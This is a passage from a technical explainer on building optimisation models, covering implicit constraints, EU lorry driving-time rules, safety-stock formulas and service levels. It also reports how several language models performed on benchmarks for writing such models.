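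It is clearer to write s₁ = k₁ − b₁, where k₁ is the stock, b₁ is the backlog and neither can be negative. The modeller can then charge for storage and lateness separately, or forbid lateness with b₁ = 0, and readers can see which choice the model contains.

### Physical balances

The two stock equations are balances, also called conservation constraints. For any place and period, the opening stock plus whatever arrives or gets made equals whatever leaves plus the closing stock. A model with separate variables for cabinets made and cabinets sold needs an equation like this to connect them. Without it, the best plan is to sell as many cabinets as the market will take and make none.

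One hint in OptiMind concerns networks of pipes, roads or warehouses. If the optimisation model constrains only the places where goods start and finish, goods can appear or vanish at the points between them, so every point needs its own balance constraint. Zhang and colleagues also list swapped signs for inflow and outflow among the recurring errors of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they started from.

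A balance can also be too strict. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test problems, some regions have more medicine than they need and others have less, and the task is to cover the shortages at the lowest cost. GPT-OSS-20B allowed only direct shipments from surplus regions to regions with shortages, on the grounds that shipping between surplus regions could only add cost. This was wrong because two short trips through a third region can cost less than one direct trip. Since there was more medicine in total than the regions needed, the balance also had to be an inequality, with each region ending up with at least its requirement. With hints, the original model allowed the indirect routes but still handled the surplus wrongly. The version that Zhang and colleagues had trained got both right.

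Some quantities do not follow a balance. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues give the example of information in a network, which need not be conserved, since a computer can send the same file to ten others and still have it. Food spoils and water evaporates, so their balances need a term for losses.

The first period is easy to forget because its opening stock comes from outside the plan. *FrontierOR* includes a similar case about scheduling power generators that all start switched off. Qwen3.8-Max limited how fast output could rise from one period to the next but did not limit the rise in the first period. In its plan, a generator started at 166.88 units, although it could reach at most 140. Claude Fable 5 wrote a separate constraint for the first period and passed.

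#### Constraints from physics and queueing

Other entailed constraints require a formula that the person describing the problem may never have heard of. Suppose 20 customers an hour come to a repair counter and each takes six minutes on average. That is two hours of work per hour, so a plain capacity constraint accepts two clerks. But customers arrive at random, and with two clerks the queue would grow without end. The Erlang C formula gives the share of customers who have to wait when n clerks face a hours of work per hour, on standard assumptions about random arrivals and service times:

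```
W = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

share who wait = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + W)
```

With a = 2, 44% of customers have to wait when there are three clerks, and 17% when there are four. The formula follows from how queues behave, but the modeller still has to ask what share the owner will tolerate, because that is an operating policy.

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints of this kind with a benchmark called Text2Opt-Bench. In one group of problems, the language model had to calculate transport costs from map coordinates. In another, it had to derive the power lost in transmission lines from Ohm's law, which makes the loss grow with the square of the current. A third group used the Erlang C formula for staffing. Each group had 50 problems, and the table gives the percentage that each language model solved on the first attempt.

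| Language model | Distances | Power losses | Queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 64 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 54 | 66 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 90 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 16 | 10 |

Almost all the models could compute distances, and the strongest usually got the other two right. To find out why the rest failed, Gao and colleagues put the numbers in a separate file, so the models no longer had to copy them, and allowed up to three rounds of correction with feedback based on the right answer. The three strongest models then solved 98–100% of the queueing problems, so they had known the formula and mostly made copying errors. The same help left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 66% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 86% on power losses, and GPT-5 fell to 80%, so those errors seem to be in the constraint itself.

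*OR-LLM-Bench*, a related project by the same team (Gao, Ge and colleagues), reaches a similar conclusion in its abstract. It lists implicit constraints among the challenges and reports that leading models reliably infer a problem's broad structure but struggle to attach large amounts of data to the right variables.

### How well language models supply signs and whole numbers

Text2Opt-Bench states whole-unit requirements outright, so results for formulas do not carry over to them. A typical brief calls a product "whole-batch only" and adds that partial batches are not possible. The benchmark still could not have shown how often a language model got this wrong, because Gao and colleagues sorted the failures on their resource-allocation problems by counting variables and constraints. If both counts were right but the answer was wrong, they recorded a copying error. Letting a whole-number variable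 take fractions changes neither count, so they would have recorded that mistake as a copying error too.

*FrontierOR* is closer to what is needed, since it leaves common-sense properties out of its descriptions and checks them in the answers. The best of twelve language models, Claude Fable 5, produced a feasible plan in 69% of the large test cases. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 58%, GPT-5.6 Sol 34% and Llama 4 Maverick 9%. These figures are weak evidence about signs and whole numbers specifically, because a program also failed if it found no feasible plan within an hour. None of the five categories in the error analysis is for variable types. Constraint errors, typically missing capacity limits or flow balances, made up 39.1% of the labels for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest category for Claude Fable 5 was ordinary programming mistakes, at 32.0%.

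Two details suggest that common-sense properties are not the main obstacle there. Gurobi, the only optimisation solver available, makes variables non-negative by default, so the constraint applies even if the language model omits it. The researchers also gave five of the stronger models the full mathematical formulation for 50 tasks. Average feasibility fell from 49% to 46%, when it should have risen a good deal if missing properties were the main cause of failure. Claude Fable 5 improved from 62% to 68%, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 42% to 31%.

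Older evidence points to more trouble with variable types. In *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, built a library of lessons from problems it had failed. Of the lessons on general formulation, 66.7% concerned how variables are defined, including confusion between continuous and whole-number variables. This figure does not measure how often GPT-4o made such errors.

#### Three rules for choosing a default

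The people who build these systems disagree about what a language model should do when a problem description leaves a constraint unstated. OptiMUS tends to assume whole numbers. Its main example is a factory that makes "several products", and the program lists non-negative and whole production quantities as constraints although the description mentions neither. The products could be paint and glue, which needn't be made in whole units. In a later illustration of how OptiMUS corrects code, the production variables are continuous.

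One of the hints that GPT-5 wrote for OptiMind is to do the opposite and treat production quantities as continuous unless the problem explicitly requires whole units. GPT-5 wrote these hints by comparing wrong answers with reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues list unwarranted whole-number requirements among GPT-OSS-20B's recurring errors. The hint probably helps on textbook problems whose answer keys allow fractions, but in the workshop example it would result in 5.33 benches.

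*SemOPT* (2026) has the better rule, which depends on what the quantity is. Its prompt specifies whole numbers for people and counts, and continuous values for rates and amounts, though half-time staff would still be an exception. The prompt also requires the language model to list its assumptions, with non-negativity as an example, which gives the owner a chance to object.

### How benchmarks score a fractional answer

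When a brief does not make clear whether a quantity must be a whole number, a benchmark's score depends on what the author of the answer key assumed. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between scoring that compares only the final objective value and scoring that compares the optimisation model itself with a reference model.

Under the first, the size of the permitted error matters. The workshop's fractional plan earns 3,433 euros, which is 0.98% more than the correct 3,400. Gao and colleagues accept a difference of 0.01% and Zhang and colleagues about one part in a million, so both would mark it wrong. AMAO's margin is about 1%, so it could accept the plan. *FrontierOR* also has a margin of 1%, but its grader checks the plan itself and would reject one that includes a third of a bench.

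Zhang and colleagues had specialists check three benchmarks. It was unclear whether quantities had to be whole numbers or could be fractional in 43 MAMO-Complex problems (20.4%), 4% of IndustryOR problems and no OptMATH problems. The team corrected the answers to these problems and added a sentence to each specifying which was meant. This makes the scores fairer, but the corrected problems no longer test whether a language model can work out the missing requirement itself.

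Their own example shows how easily an answer key goes wrong. A company has 40 hours a week to make two products. Product A earns £30 and takes six hours, and product B earns £10 and takes three. The company must make at least three times as many of B as of A. A unit of A needs four times as much storage as a unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A a week. The original key gave £146.67, and the corrected key gives £160. Requiring whole units cannot explain the increase, because it can only lower the best result. The description also leaves open whether B takes up the same storage, so there are four possible answers:

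| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the storage | £146.67 | £140 |
| The storage limit applies only to A | £160 | £150 |

The new answer of £160 comes from making 2⅔ units of A and eight of B, so the correction seems to have changed the reading of the storage rule but still allows fractional units. A language model that assumed whole units would be marked wrong under both answer keys, whichever way it read the rule.

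A missing non-negativity constraint is harder to catch by comparing objective values, because at 500 euros a cabinet the workshop's answer is the same with or without it. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) criticises training methods that rely on solver results because they can miss an omitted constraint that leaves the best value unchanged. Such cases may be rare on existing problems. Kong and colleagues checked the programs that AlphaOPT had accepted for reaching the right value and found only three (0.8%) with a flaw, each a slightly wrong variable type that did not affect the result.

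Comparing the models themselves avoids the problem if the comparison covers the variables as well as the constraints. *ORGEval* (2025) does this for whole numbers by recording whether each variable is integer or continuous. A simpler check is to run the same program on several sets of data, which Kong and colleagues suggest for future work. For the workshop, one extra run with cabinets at 600 euros would expose the missing limit.

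## Labour rules and regulatory limits

Without knowing anything about the business, a modeller can work out that the number of cabinets must be whole or that stock has to come from somewhere, but not what external rules require. Common sense suggests that a lorry driver needs breaks, but only someone who knows the law can say whether it requires one after four hours of driving or after six. Legislators set this limit and can change it, and it may not apply to the driver in question.

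Driving limits for lorries are a good example because they look simple. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) limits a driver to nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. It also limits driving to 56 hours a week and 90 hours over any two consecutive weeks. These limits still apply today, although legislators have changed much of the surrounding regulation.

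### When a rule applies

Until the end of June 2026, the regulation covered goods vehicles only if they weighed more than 3.5 tonnes fully loaded. The European Labour Authority (ELA) announced in *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* that from 1 July the regulation would also cover vans above 2.5 tonnes, but only in cross-border transport and in cabotage, which is domestic transport by a foreign haulier. The limits therefore now apply to a French courier who takes other firms' parcels from Lille to Ghent in a three-tonne van, but not if the same courier drives from Lille to Paris.

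A member state can set lower driving-time limits than the European ones for journeys within its own territory, taking account of collective agreements. Employers and unions can also agree on terms that are better for drivers. Governments sometimes loosen the limits temporarily. The European Commission's *Temporary exceptions submitted by EU and third countries under Article 14* (2024) lists an exception for deliveries throughout Spain that raised the daily limit from 9 hours to 11, the weekly limit from 56 to 60 and the two-week limit from 90 to 102. Under that exception, a driver could drive 55 hours in five days.

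Coach firms need different constraints again. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258* (2024) changed the break and rest rules for occasional passenger services. According to the EU guidance page *EU rules for working in road transport*, coach drivers on some trips abroad can work up to 12 days in a row if they take long rests before and after.

Some deliveries are exempt from the limits. An exemption that the European Union rewrote in 2020 covers vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes that deliver craft-made goods within 100 kilometres of the firm's base, provided the firm is not selling transport and driving is not the driver's main job. If the workshop delivers its own furniture in a seven-tonne lorry, the joiner could probably take benches to a dealer 90 kilometres away without observing the limits, but not to one 110 kilometres away. If the owner hired a full-time driver, she would lose the exemption even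 for the nearer dealer.

Even people in the trade find it hard to know which rules apply. The transport news site trans.info reports that the question it currently gets most often is whether business owners who deliver their own goods abroad in a 3.5-tonne van need a tachograph, the device that records driving times. The site replies that carrying one's own goods is not enough to determine the answer.

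A brief about deliveries is therefore likely to lack both the rule and the facts that determine whether it applies. To write the correct limit, a language model would need the vehicle's weight, the route, the date, the driver's main job and whose goods are on board.

### Driving limits in the model

Take an invented haulage firm that is clearly subject to the regulation:

> We have one lorry driver, who works Monday to Friday. He can't drive more than 56 hours a week. How many hours of driving can we plan?

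A literal model includes only the weekly cap and gives 56 hours over five days, which is more than 11 hours a day. A modeller who remembers only part of the law might add a limit of ten hours a day, which would lower the answer to 50. That schedule would still break the law, because only two of the five days may exceed nine hours.

The correct model needs a yes-or-no variable for each day. Let dₜ be the hours of driving on day t, and let zₜ be 1 if the firm uses an extension that day and 0 if it does not:

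```
maximise    d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅
subject to  dₜ ≤ 9 + zₜ                      for each day t
            z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ ≤ 2
            d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ ≤ 56
            dₜ ≥ 0, and zₜ is 0 or 1
```

In a five-day week, the firm can plan at most 5 × 9 + 2 = 47 hours, so the 56-hour cap makes no difference. With six driving days, the daily limits allow 6 × 9 + 2 = 56 hours, exactly the cap.

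If the modeller forgets to make zₜ a yes-or-no variable, the solver can set it to 0.4 on all five days. The driver then drives 9.4 hours every day, which breaks the law on three of the five days because he is allowed only two extensions. The weekly total is still 47 hours, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

The law's definitions of a day and a week also affect the model. Daily driving time runs from the end of one daily rest period to the start of the next, regardless of the calendar date, so t should count shifts for a night driver. A week runs from midnight at the start of Monday to midnight at the end of Sunday. A shift that runs from Sunday evening into Monday therefore counts as one day of driving, but its hours fall in two weeks.

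The firm cannot plan 47 hours every week either, because two such weeks make 94 hours and the limit is 90. If D is this week's total and D₀ is last week's, the model needs the constraint

```
D₀ + D ≤ 90
```

After a 47-hour week the driver may drive 43 hours the next week, and after a 56-hour week only 34. D₀, the hours driven in the previous week, comes from outside the plan, like the opening stock in an inventory balance, so somebody has to look it up in the driver's records.

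#### The break rule

After four and a half hours of driving, a driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes unless he starts a rest period. He can split the break into two parts, the first at least 15 minutes long and the second at least 30.

Breaks do not count as driving, so this rule does not directly reduce the 47 hours. It makes the working day longer, and the length of the day has a limit too. Normally a driver needs 11 hours of rest in every 24, which leaves 13 hours for driving, breaks and other work. Let bₜ be the number of full breaks on day t and wₜ the hours of other work, such as loading:

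```
dₜ ≤ 4.5 (bₜ + 1)
dₜ + 0.75 bₜ + wₜ ≤ 13
bₜ ≥ 0 and whole
```

Nine hours of driving require one break and ten hours require two, so the tenth hour adds an hour and three-quarters to the day. If the driver also loads for two hours a day, a day with two breaks has room for only 9.5 hours of driving, and the five-day maximum falls from 47 hours to 46. The firm can recover the lost hour by shortening the driver's rest to nine hours after the two long days. The law allows up to three of these reductions between weekly rests, and the model would need another yes-or-no variable per day to represent them.

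Loading has a much larger effect over a whole season. The European Union's guidance page gives a separate limit on working time, which includes loading, cleaning and paperwork. A driver can work 60 hours in an exceptional week, but the average over four months must not exceed 48. Ten hours of loading a week would leave an average of 38 for driving. The most important limit for this firm therefore comes from a different law, which the driving regulation mentions but does not set out in detail.

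Counting breaks is enough if the driver can stop anywhere, but on a delivery route the position of each break matters too. Suppose a round trip has two stops and three legs of three hours each. If the driver can stop anywhere, he needs one break and the trip takes 9.75 hours, excluding unloading. If he can park only at the two stops, he has to take a full break at both, because skipping either would mean driving for six hours without a break. The trip then takes 10.5 hours. With a lay-by halfway along the second leg, he could take a single break there and finish in 9.75 hours.

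To represent this, the modeller can keep track of the driving time since the last break. Let aᵢ be that time on arrival at stop i, let τᵢ be the driving time from stop i to the next one, and let kᵢ be 1 if the driver takes a full break at stop i:

```
aᵢ₊₁ ≥ aᵢ + τᵢ − 4.5 kᵢ
aᵢ₊₁ ≥ τᵢ
aᵢ ≤ 4.5
```

Without a break (kᵢ = 0), the next leg adds to the running total. With a break (kᵢ = 1), the first line has no effect, and the second line restarts the total at the length of the next leg. Each break must also delay all later arrival times by 45 minutes. The model must include lay-bys and service areas as possible stops, or the solver cannot schedule breaks there.

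Time at a customer's loading dock counts as a break only if the driver does no other work, and under the guidance even watching other people unload is work. Whether an hour at the dock can replace the 45-minute break therefore depends on who unloads the lorry at that site and whether the driver has to attend to it.

### A 40-hour agreement in the workshop

Suppose a collective agreement for joiners caps the working week at 40 hours, and one joiner does all the work in the workshop. The hours constraint becomes 4x + 7y ≤ 40, which rules out the old 47-hour plan. The owner can now earn at most 2,900 euros a week instead of 3,400. Two plans earn that amount: three benches and four cabinets in 40 hours, or eight benches and one cabinet in 39.

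The fractional optimum, here 2,967 euros, again shows that no whole-unit plan earns more. The agreement costs the owner 500 euros a week. She would presumably notice a difference that large, and it gives her good reason to check what the agreement requires.

The exact wording of the cap can change the answer. If it applies to each person and two part-timers share the 47 hours, it has no effect, and the owner still earns 3,400 euros. If one joiner does all the work but the agreement allows the 40 hours to be averaged over two weeks, the owner can plan five benches and three cabinets in the first week (41 hours) and eight benches and one cabinet in the second (39 hours). This earns 5,900 euros, 100 more than two weeks under a strict weekly cap. Neither a language model given only "joiners work 40 hours" nor an owner who has not read the agreement can tell which version applies.

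### From the legal text to the constraint

The modeller first needs to know where the work takes place, on which dates the plan will run, and the details that exemptions depend on, such as the vehicle's weight. The dates matter because a plan made in June for July may have to follow rules that only take effect in July.

The modeller next needs the version of the text that applies on those dates. The European Union's original 2006 text has the correct driving limits, but its weight threshold is 3.5 tonnes and it has no exemption for craft-made goods, so a modeller who used it could apply the right limits to the wrong vehicles. EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law, links that text to a consolidated version dated 31 December 2024, which combines the original with later amendments. Britain has its own amended version of the regulation under the same number.

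The modeller should then write the clause beside the constraint, with a note of the exemptions and anything left out. For an invented trip with an 18-tonne lorry, the record might be:

```
# Daily driving limit
# Source:         Regulation (EC) No 561/2006, Article 6(1)
# Version:        consolidated text of 31 December 2024
# Applies to:     18-tonne lorry, Lyon to Turin, goods for hire
# Exemptions:     Articles 3 and 13 checked, none fits
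# Left out:       Article 12 (extra time in exceptional cases)
# Confirmed by:   transport manager, 6 October 2026
drive[t] <= 9 + extension[t]
```

In exceptional circumstances, Article 12 allows a driver to exceed the daily and weekly limits by up to one hour to get home for a weekly rest, or by up to two hours if the driver takes a 30-minute break first and the rest is a full one. The extra time must not endanger road safety, and the driver has to make up for it with additional rest. A plan that uses the extra hour every Friday is not exceptional, so the constraint should leave the hour out. The modeller should note the omission so that anyone who later compares the constraint with the law can see that it was deliberate.

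Finally, someone who knows the field has to confirm the result, since the firm is legally responsible for its plan. Even inspectors need help with the wording of these rules, and the European Commission publishes questions and answers so that drivers, firms and inspectors across the EU apply them in the same way. Its answers take account of an October 2024 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. A transport manager may not read algebra, but can easily say whether five days of 9.4 hours are legal, so asking the manager to check a few sample plans is probably a better test than asking them to check the formula.

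#### Memory and retrieval

These driving limits probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model may well add the nine-hour limit without being asked. It is less likely to add lesser-known rules, such as the two-week cap or the rule about craft-made goods. Most writing about the regulation predates July 2026 and gives the threshold as 3.5 tonnes, so the model may well use that figure. A limit that the model adds from its training data comes without a clause or a date, so the user has nothing to check it against.

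A language model's memory is still useful for listing the rules that somebody should look up. If the model lists driving time, working time and vehicle weight as possible limits on a delivery plan, the worst result of a wrong suggestion is that somebody spends a few minutes searching for a rule that doesn't apply. But a wrong limit put straight into the constraints may make the plan illegal.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval helps with formulation in general. Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, built a collection of 500 artificial problems with solutions, and had a program find the ones most similar to each new problem and show them to Qwen3-30B. Accuracy rose from 40% to 72% on the simple word problems in NL4OPT, and from 32% to 56% on the harder MAMO Complex. However, the program retrieved worked examples rather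 than laws, and an example can help even if it merely resembles the new problem. A retrieved law has to apply to the problem, and a search program would rate the European and British versions of the regulation as almost equally similar to a delivery in Kent.

### Evidence from power grids

The closest experimental evidence comes from electricity. Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, in which they choose each power station's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adapt a standard optimisation model of this problem to new circumstances. Four specialists wrote 121 test cases based on published research.

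Some requests in ProOPF state the numbers, such as 10% more demand at a certain point in the grid. Others describe a situation, and the reader has to work out the consequences. One mentions a heatwave and the risk that hot power lines will sag, and an engineer would infer that the lines can safely carry less power. In about half the cases, the language model also had to change the structure of the optimisation model, for instance by requiring that the grid keep working if a component fails.

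The table shows the percentage of cases each language model got right with worked examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Numbers given | Numbers implied | Numbers given, new structure | Numbers implied, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.4 | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 6.7 | 31.0 | 0 |
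| Qwen3-30B | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training on similar cases | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 11.5 |

The drop from the first column to the second is striking because the grading program supplied the exact values afterwards, so the language models mainly had to work out which quantities would change and make them adjustable. The best off-the-shelf models managed this in two cases out of 30. Shen and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of knowledge of the field. Poor programming must explain some of them too, since GPT-5.2 failed two-thirds of even the easiest cases and often wrote code that did not run. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

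Shen and colleagues then gave two of the language models instructions for changing the standard optimisation model, sample programs, and guidelines for turning descriptions of a situation into changes in the numbers. On the cases with implied numbers and no new structure, GPT-5.2 went from two correct answers to eight out of 30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from two to seven. On the hardest group of 26 cases, both started with none correct; GPT-5.2 rose to seven and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to six. This supports giving a language model the relevant rules instead of relying on its memory. But both models still got roughly three-quarters of these cases wrong, and the researchers added all three kinds of help at once, so it is unclear how much the guidelines contributed.

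ProOPF takes its limits from physics and grid operating practice, and none of its cases requires a language model to supply a legal limit that the request leaves out. Its results therefore do not show how often a model would include the two-week cap when planning for a haulage firm. They do suggest that a model can handle stated numbers well and still miss what a situation implies.

A related experiment supports leaving the planning itself to a solver. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly small language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on writing a power grid's operating plan directly. The plans satisfied only about 55–60% of the constraints. On a 14-point grid, one model kept every generator and nearly every voltage within limits, but the power flows balanced at only 7.5% of the points. Each generator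 limit applies to a single number, like the nine-hour day, while the balances tie many numbers together, as the two-week cap and the break rule do on a smaller scale. A roster that a language model writes directly could likewise have no day over ten hours and still break the law over two weeks.

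## Safety stock and other operating policies

A modeller can look up what the law requires, but not how much spare stock a business should keep. Two wholesalers might sell the same door hinge, each averaging 100 sales a day and waiting nine days for a delivery from the factory. One supplies builders who would go to a competitor after a single missed order, so she keeps plenty in reserve. The other is short of cash and accepts that she will sometimes run out. An expert on the hinge trade could tell both owners what each level of stock would cost and how often they would run out, but not which level to prefer.

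Leaving the policy out of the model is also a choice. If an optimisation model treats the demand forecast as certain and includes storage costs, the cheapest plan is for stock to run out just as the next delivery arrives. Demand exceeds an unbiased forecast about half the time, so the wholesaler would run out before about half of her deliveries.

### The safety-stock formula

Safety stock is the extra stock a firm keeps in case demand is higher than expected. The standard formula assumes that the firm places an order as soon as its stock, including anything already on order, falls to a fixed level called the reorder point. That stock must last for the lead time, the L days until the new order arrives.

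Let μ be the average daily demand and σ its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average. If each day's demand is independent of the others, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Demand over the lead time therefore has

```
mean                  L μ
variance              L σ²
standard deviation    σ √L
```

If this total roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, stock that is z standard deviations above the mean will be enough with probability Φ(z), a figure found in any statistical table. This gives

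```
reorder point = L μ + z σ √L
safety stock  = z σ √L
```

Suppose the hinge wholesaler's daily demand has a standard deviation of 20 units. With a nine-day lead time, σ√L is 20 × 3 = 60. A 95% chance of not running out requires z = 1.645 and a safety stock of about 99 hinges. A 99% chance requires z = 2.326 and about 140 hinges, so going from 95% to 99% increases the safety stock by more than 40%.

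The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If all nine days tend to be busy or quiet together, the deviations no longer cancel out. In the extreme case, the standard deviation over the lead time is 9 × 20 = 180, and the 95% safety stock is 296 hinges. If the wholesaler checks her stock only every seven days, it may have to last 16 days, which requires a safety stock of 132 hinges. The deviation and the lead time must also use the same unit of time. ASCM's *Safety stock a contingency plan to keep supply chains flying high*, an explainer from a professional body for supply-chain managers, gives the example of weekly sales data and a two-week lead time, where the weekly deviation must be multiplied by √2.

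If the lead time itself varies, with standard deviation σ_L, the formula becomes

```
safety stock = z √(L σ² + μ² σ_L²)
```

Baudin (2012) describes a spreadsheet that mistakenly used L²σ instead of Lσ² in this formula. It also assumed that lead times deviated by 20% of their average, because nobody had data on how much they varied. For the hinges, that assumption would mean a deviation of 1.8 days and would raise the 95% safety stock from 99 to 312. The wrong term would then lower it only to 303, so the error would be hard to see. According to Baudin, the spreadsheet's results made no sense, but nobody noticed because they caused no shortage. People complain about shortages much sooner than about excess stock, so a made-up number that is too high can stay in a model for years.

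### What a 95% service level means

The 95% in the example is a cycle service level, the share of order cycles in which the firm does not run out. Managers may instead mean the fill rate, which is the share of demand that the firm meets from stock. *Note on Inventory Service Levels*, a teaching note hosted by MIT, calculates the fill rate by dividing the expected shortage per cycle by the order size Q:

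```
fill rate = 1 − σ √L × G(z) / Q
G(z)      = φ(z) − z (1 − Φ(z))
```

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z. If the wholesaler orders 1,000 hinges at a time and keeps no safety stock, she runs out in half of all cycles. But the shortage averages only 24 hinges per cycle, so she still fills 97.6% of demand. The safety stock she needs depends on which measure she has in mind:

| Target | Safety stock if it is a cycle service level | Safety stock if it is a fill rate |
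|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99 | None |
| 99% | 140 | 36 |

An owner who cannot name a percentage may find it easier to compare costs. Let c_u be the cost of being one hinge short and c_o the cost of having one too many. If F is the chance that the current stock is enough, an extra hinge is worth adding as long as (1 − F) × c_u is greater than F × c_o. The best service level is therefore

```
F = c_u / (c_u + c_o)
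```

This fraction is called the critical ratio, and *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) also treats it as a service level. If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the ratio is 80%. A 95% target implies that a shortage costs 19 times as much, and a 99% target implies 99 times. An owner who wants 99% but says a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus should reconsider one of the two figures. The service level is still a policy choice, because c_u includes the loss of customers who never come back, and the owner has to judge how much they are worth.

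### Late deliveries and lost sales

When the wholesaler runs out, her customers may wait or buy elsewhere. If they wait, the shortage becomes a backlog, as with the workshop's late cabinet. If they leave, only actual sales reduce the stock:

```
stock = previous stock + arrivals − sales
sales ≤ demand
```

Suppose she has 100 hinges, sells 100 a day and will receive 300 on the morning of day 3. She runs out after day 1 and cannot serve anyone on day 2. An order placed now would arrive on day 5. If the customers from day 2 wait, they take 100 of the 300 hinges, and she will be 100 short on day 5. If they leave, the delivery lasts through day 5. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, when sales are lost, the textbook calculation overstates the coming shortfall by exactly the number of sales lost in the meantime.

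Researchers differ on whether to assume that customers will wait when an item is out of stock. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, assume lost sales and call them the norm in practice, while the multi-period tasks in Zhao, Xie and colleagues' *AIM-Bench* (2025) let customers wait. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, list whether customers will wait among the things that small retailers know but don't have in their data, along with service targets, minimum orders and rounding to full cases. A modeller who has only the brief therefore needs to ask.

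### Spare capacity, minimum orders and announced plans

Spare capacity is easy to add to a model but can be expensive. If the furniture workshop's owner wants five hours a week free for urgent repairs, the hours constraint becomes 4x + 7y ≤ 42. The best plan is then seven benches and two cabinets, which earns 3,100 euros instead of 3,400. Keeping those hours free is worthwhile only if the repairs are worth at least 300 euros a week to her, in income or goodwill, which only she can judge.

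A minimum order size needs a yes-or-no variable, because the firm can also order nothing. If q is the order, u is 1 when the firm orders and 0 when it doesn't, and 2,000 is the most it would ever buy, the constraint is

```
200 u ≤ q ≤ 2,000 u
```

Writing q ≥ 200 would force the firm to order at least 200 hinges every week. If the wholesaler needs only 50 hinges one week, she can drop a minimum she set herself to avoid paperwork, but not one the supplier set.

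Firms also limit changes to a plan that they have already announced, since staff have arranged their shifts and suppliers have bought materials. Let x̄ₜ be the announced quantity for week t, aₜ any increase and rₜ any reduction:

```
xₜ = x̄ₜ + aₜ − rₜ
aₜ, rₜ ≥ 0
(a₁ + r₁) + (a₂ + r₂) + … ≤ K
```

The owner chooses K, the total change she will accept. The modeller can freeze the next two weeks by setting their increases and reductions to zero. Without such a limit, a solver that runs every morning may rearrange the whole month's plan to save a few euros.

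### Buffers that do harm

Adding safety stock does harm if the demand forecast already includes a buffer. Suppose the sales team expects to sell 900 hinges over the nine days but reports 990 to be on the safe side. Adding a safety stock of 99 gives a reorder point of 1,089, which is 189 above expected demand. The cycle service level is then about 99.9%, and the wholesaler pays to store 90 more hinges than her policy calls for. A language model that receives only the 990 cannot detect the padding. Comparing past forecasts with actual sales can reveal it, because a forecast without padding is too low about as often as it is too high.

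Another common mistake is to write safety stock as a hard constraint, one that no plan may break. Suppose the wholesaler starts the week with 150 hinges, 400 are due to arrive, and customers want 500. She can serve everyone and finish with 50. If the model requires at least 99 hinges at the end of every week, it is infeasible, even though she keeps a reserve for weeks like this one.

The result is worse if the model allows lost sales. The solver then finds a feasible plan in which only 451 hinges are sold and demand for the other 49 goes unmet, even though 99 are in the warehouse. The solver's output would not flag this as an error.

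A soft constraint lets the plan fall below the target at a price. Let Iₜ be the stock at the end of week t, uₜ the number of hinges missing from the reserve and p the penalty for each missing hinge per week:

```
minimise    other costs + p (u₁ + u₂ + …)
subject to  Iₜ + uₜ ≥ 99     for each week t
            uₜ ≥ 0
```

In the shortage week, u₁ is 49 and every customer gets served, provided that p is not too high.

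The other costs in the model limit the choice of p. If storing a hinge costs 0.05 euros a week, p must exceed that, or the solver will never build up a reserve. Suppose a missed sale costs 4 euros and the next delivery is two weeks away. Turning away one customer keeps a hinge in the reserve at the end of both weeks and avoids 2p in penalties, so p should stay below about 2 euros. A penalty of a million euros, meant to make the model safe, would make the solver turn customers away again.

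Between 0.05 and 2 euros, the penalty p is a policy choice. The modeller can ask the owner how much extra she would pay to have a missing hinge back in stock a week sooner. If she would pay up to one euro extra per hinge for express delivery, p should be one euro. The modeller can check her answer by running the model with a few different penalties and showing her the resulting plans.

Some limits, such as legal limits and physical balances, should stay hard even when softening them would produce a plan. In *OptiChat*, Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) describe a system that explains optimisation models to their users. When a model is infeasible, the system adds variables like uₜ and looks for the smallest changes that would make a plan possible. Chen and colleagues point out that only some limits can move in practice. A chemical plant that cannot reach 99% purity might negotiate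 a lower standard with its customers, but it can hardly change how well the reaction works.

### How language models handle operating policies

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models could repair a broken supply-chain model and produce a sensible plan. Each supply chain had two to five stages between factory and shop. A program inserted one error, such as a capacity far below demand or a minimum order larger than the factory could supply, and most errors made the model infeasible. The language model had up to 20 steps to repair it and could use the solver to find which constraints conflicted. The repaired model then had to pass checks on whether stock levels were stable, whether orders swung much more than demand, where stock was held and whether the cost figures were intact.

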